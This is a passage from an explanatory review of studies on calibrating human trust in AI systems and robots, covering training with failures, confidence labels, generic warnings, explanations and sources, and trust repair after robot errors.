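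The set of 15 cases that people received explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. This may be partly because calibration was measured as the difference between people's judgements and the AI's actual performance, which varied between sets. If people gave similar ratings whatever they saw, those who received a set on which the AI performed unusually badly would be badly calibrated. Calibration also did not improve as people worked through the cases, but they never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn from the AI's mistakes.

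### Training that includes failures

Training can provide the feedback that these participants lacked. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half of them saw it fail during training, when it raised no alarm for two faults out of ten.

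In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%, because the first group had by then experienced a failure too.

However, students seemed to learn only about the kind of failure they had experienced. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Some of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Similarly, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that wrong diagnoses in training led people to check the aid's diagnoses more, but not to watch more closely while the aid was silent. Trainers would therefore need to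 demonstrate each important kind of failure. Both experiments were small, with only 23 students in the analysis of the first, but their results agree.

A chatbot can fail in far more ways than an alarm. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide which of a language model's weaknesses are worth teaching:

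coverage = the model's errors on one type of question ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers on that type ÷ right answers on that type

A useful lesson about a machine's mistakes covers most of its errors and few of its right answers. "It struggles with hard problems" may cover most errors, but it also covers many right answers. In a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time on five types of problem, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. If this trend continues, there will be less to teach people about better models, because their errors will be rarer and more scattered.

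Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people about GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Afterwards, 18 were better at predicting which exam questions it would get wrong, and the average improvement was large (*d* = 0.88). But participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and the study had no untaught group for comparison. Some participants also applied the lessons to questions where they didn't fit. On questions about moral scenarios, prediction accuracy fell from 64% to 12%.

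An earlier study by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used the same lessons and found that they did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help. Both results can be true, because a person may know that a model is bad at statistics and still be unable to solve a statistics problem without it.

Even thorough general training may leave people vulnerable to a machine's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The course did not fully protect them, though without an untrained group the trial cannot show how much it helped.

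### Displays of confidence, and warnings

A machine that displays its confidence in each answer can help people choose which answers to check. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It marks 50 answers "sure", of which 48 are right, and 50 "unsure", of which 32 are right. A user who checks only the unsure answers will find 18 of the 20 errors, while one who checks 50 answers at random will find about ten. The labels help only because answers marked "unsure" are wrong more often.

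Reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve people's accuracy, trust and satisfaction, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). In an experiment with about 200 people, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explanations changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

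Displays of confidence also have limits. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which a system's stated confidence influenced what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. It also describes a case where hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy. Such hedging lowers reliance on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

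A general warning gives even less guidance because it is the same for every answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

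The margin of error included both a halving and a doubling of the odds of changing. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight usual in such experiments, so there was little excess trust for the warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students underweighted the advice. But each case fitted both diagnoses, so the trial cannot show that following the advice more often would have been better.

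### Explanations, sources and stated limits

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources with 308 people. Participants answered hard yes-or-no questions with help from an invented language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
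|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources worked as a remedy should, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

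Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though this may be because careful people click more. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly relevant, whereas *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support. It also notes that making people think before they accept advice may reduce overreliance, but requires effort from them.

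Contradictions in Theta's explanations also made people less likely to accept its wrong answers. They agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 70% when it contradicted itself. Making a model's explanations more consistent without correcting its answers could therefore remove a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

A robot can also tell users that it is unable or forbidden to do something. Malle and colleagues think this can correct unrealistic expectations, but point out that people rarely list their own abilities in conversation. A robot that does so may interrupt the work or make users suspect a problem. Such statements might seem more natural if people thought of the robot as a learner, since teachers and students often discuss what a student cannot do yet. A robot that explains itself well may create a new false impression, because people may take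 the explanation as a sign of self-awareness or concern for them.

### Repairing trust after an error

After a failure, a machine can apologise, explain what happened or promise to do better. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with TIAGo, a one-armed robot. The robot worked properly on the first puzzle and made a deliberate mistake on the second, fourth and sixth: it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it.

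People's average trust in the robot fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first mistake, and did not change significantly after later mistakes. When the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem. A vague apology saying that something might have gone wrong worked about as well as an exact explanation followed by a correction. When the robot froze, acknowledging it made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the robot had already resumed work.

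Promises are riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a promise to improve restored more trust than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that broke its promise lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

Repeated failure limits all these strategies. University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained or made a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. A robot that has failed three times may well deserve less trust than it had at the start, though the researchers present the lost trust as a problem to solve. Restoring trust fully would be justified only if people had reason to think the fault was gone.

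*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation study in which trust recovered best when the explanation blamed something outside the robot. Such an explanation is useful if the cause really was external, but otherwise it misleads people into relying on a faulty machine.

Research on chatbots has begun with what users like. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred apologies with an explanation, but disagreed about the right apology when a chatbot had invented something. Some found the apologies too long. The study did not include a chatbot that made no apology, and the fact that people preferred one apology to another does not show that they then relied on the chatbot appropriately.

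### Why correct information may not be enough

Malle and colleagues doubt that honest information alone will solve the problem, because people do not read manuals, makers have contracts to fulfil and funders to satisfy, and journalists and politicians want to see impressive technology. As a current example, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn says in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that dropping medical disclaimers may be a way for companies to win trust and increase use. The trial with medical students suggests that a one-line warning may not change much, but patients know less medicine and might react differently.

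Their other doubt is that people may react to humanlike cues even when they know the truth about the machine. Showing people the machinery inside a robot may not prevent this. In a study that Malle and colleagues cite, children who had been shown that a robot was mechanical still treated it as socially as other children did. Teaching more people to program might correct some false beliefs, but it would not change automatic reactions and would help least where schools are poor.

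Information can still be useful, though this is a good reason not to rely on it alone. Paepcke and Takayama's introductions changed what people believed about robot pets. Malle and colleagues suggest comparing people who learn a robot's limits before meeting it with people who learn them afterwards, which would help show which reactions information can change.

### Would better stories help?

Another proposal is to change the stories themselves. More realistic stories could show machines with ordinary limits and faults, and more hopeful ones might narrow the imagination gap that Vicsek and Pinter found among students in Budapest.

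The experiments in which people read a story about Telenoid or watched *Robot and Frank* give this proposal limited support, because they measured only what people said. Neither checked whether participants later used a machine more, or more sensibly, so they do not show that better stories change how people use machines.

Hopeful stories and realistic ones also have different aims. A hopeful story could help someone who refuses a useful machine because of a film, but it could also lead someone who already trusts a chatbot too much to trust it more. A realistic story could in principle help both people, though it would become outdated as machines improved. Stories about well-behaved AIs have changed how language models behave in tests, but this doesn't change what people expect of the models.

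### Calibration as the aim

Whether a remedy helps depends on how good the machine is and how much people already trust it. The table illustrates this with figures from Kim and colleagues. It shows how often people would have answered correctly if Theta had been right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming they reacted to its right and wrong answers as they did in the study.

| Theta's response | Theta right 50% of the time | Theta right 90% of the time |
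|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

With the weaker model, sources alone work best because they lead people to reject more wrong answers. With the better model, explanations alone work better than sources alone because they make people agree more with a model that is usually right. In every row, people using the better model would have done worse than if they had accepted all its answers. A warning that made them more suspicious of every answer would have added to their mistakes. If an explanation had reduced their suspicion across the board, it would have done the most harm on the questions the model got wrong.

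A remedy that only raises trust can therefore cause misuse, and one that only lowers it can cause disuse. To tell whether a remedy improves calibration, researchers need to measure how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice separately. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, both explanations and sources made people more confident, but only sources made them less likely to accept a wrong answer.
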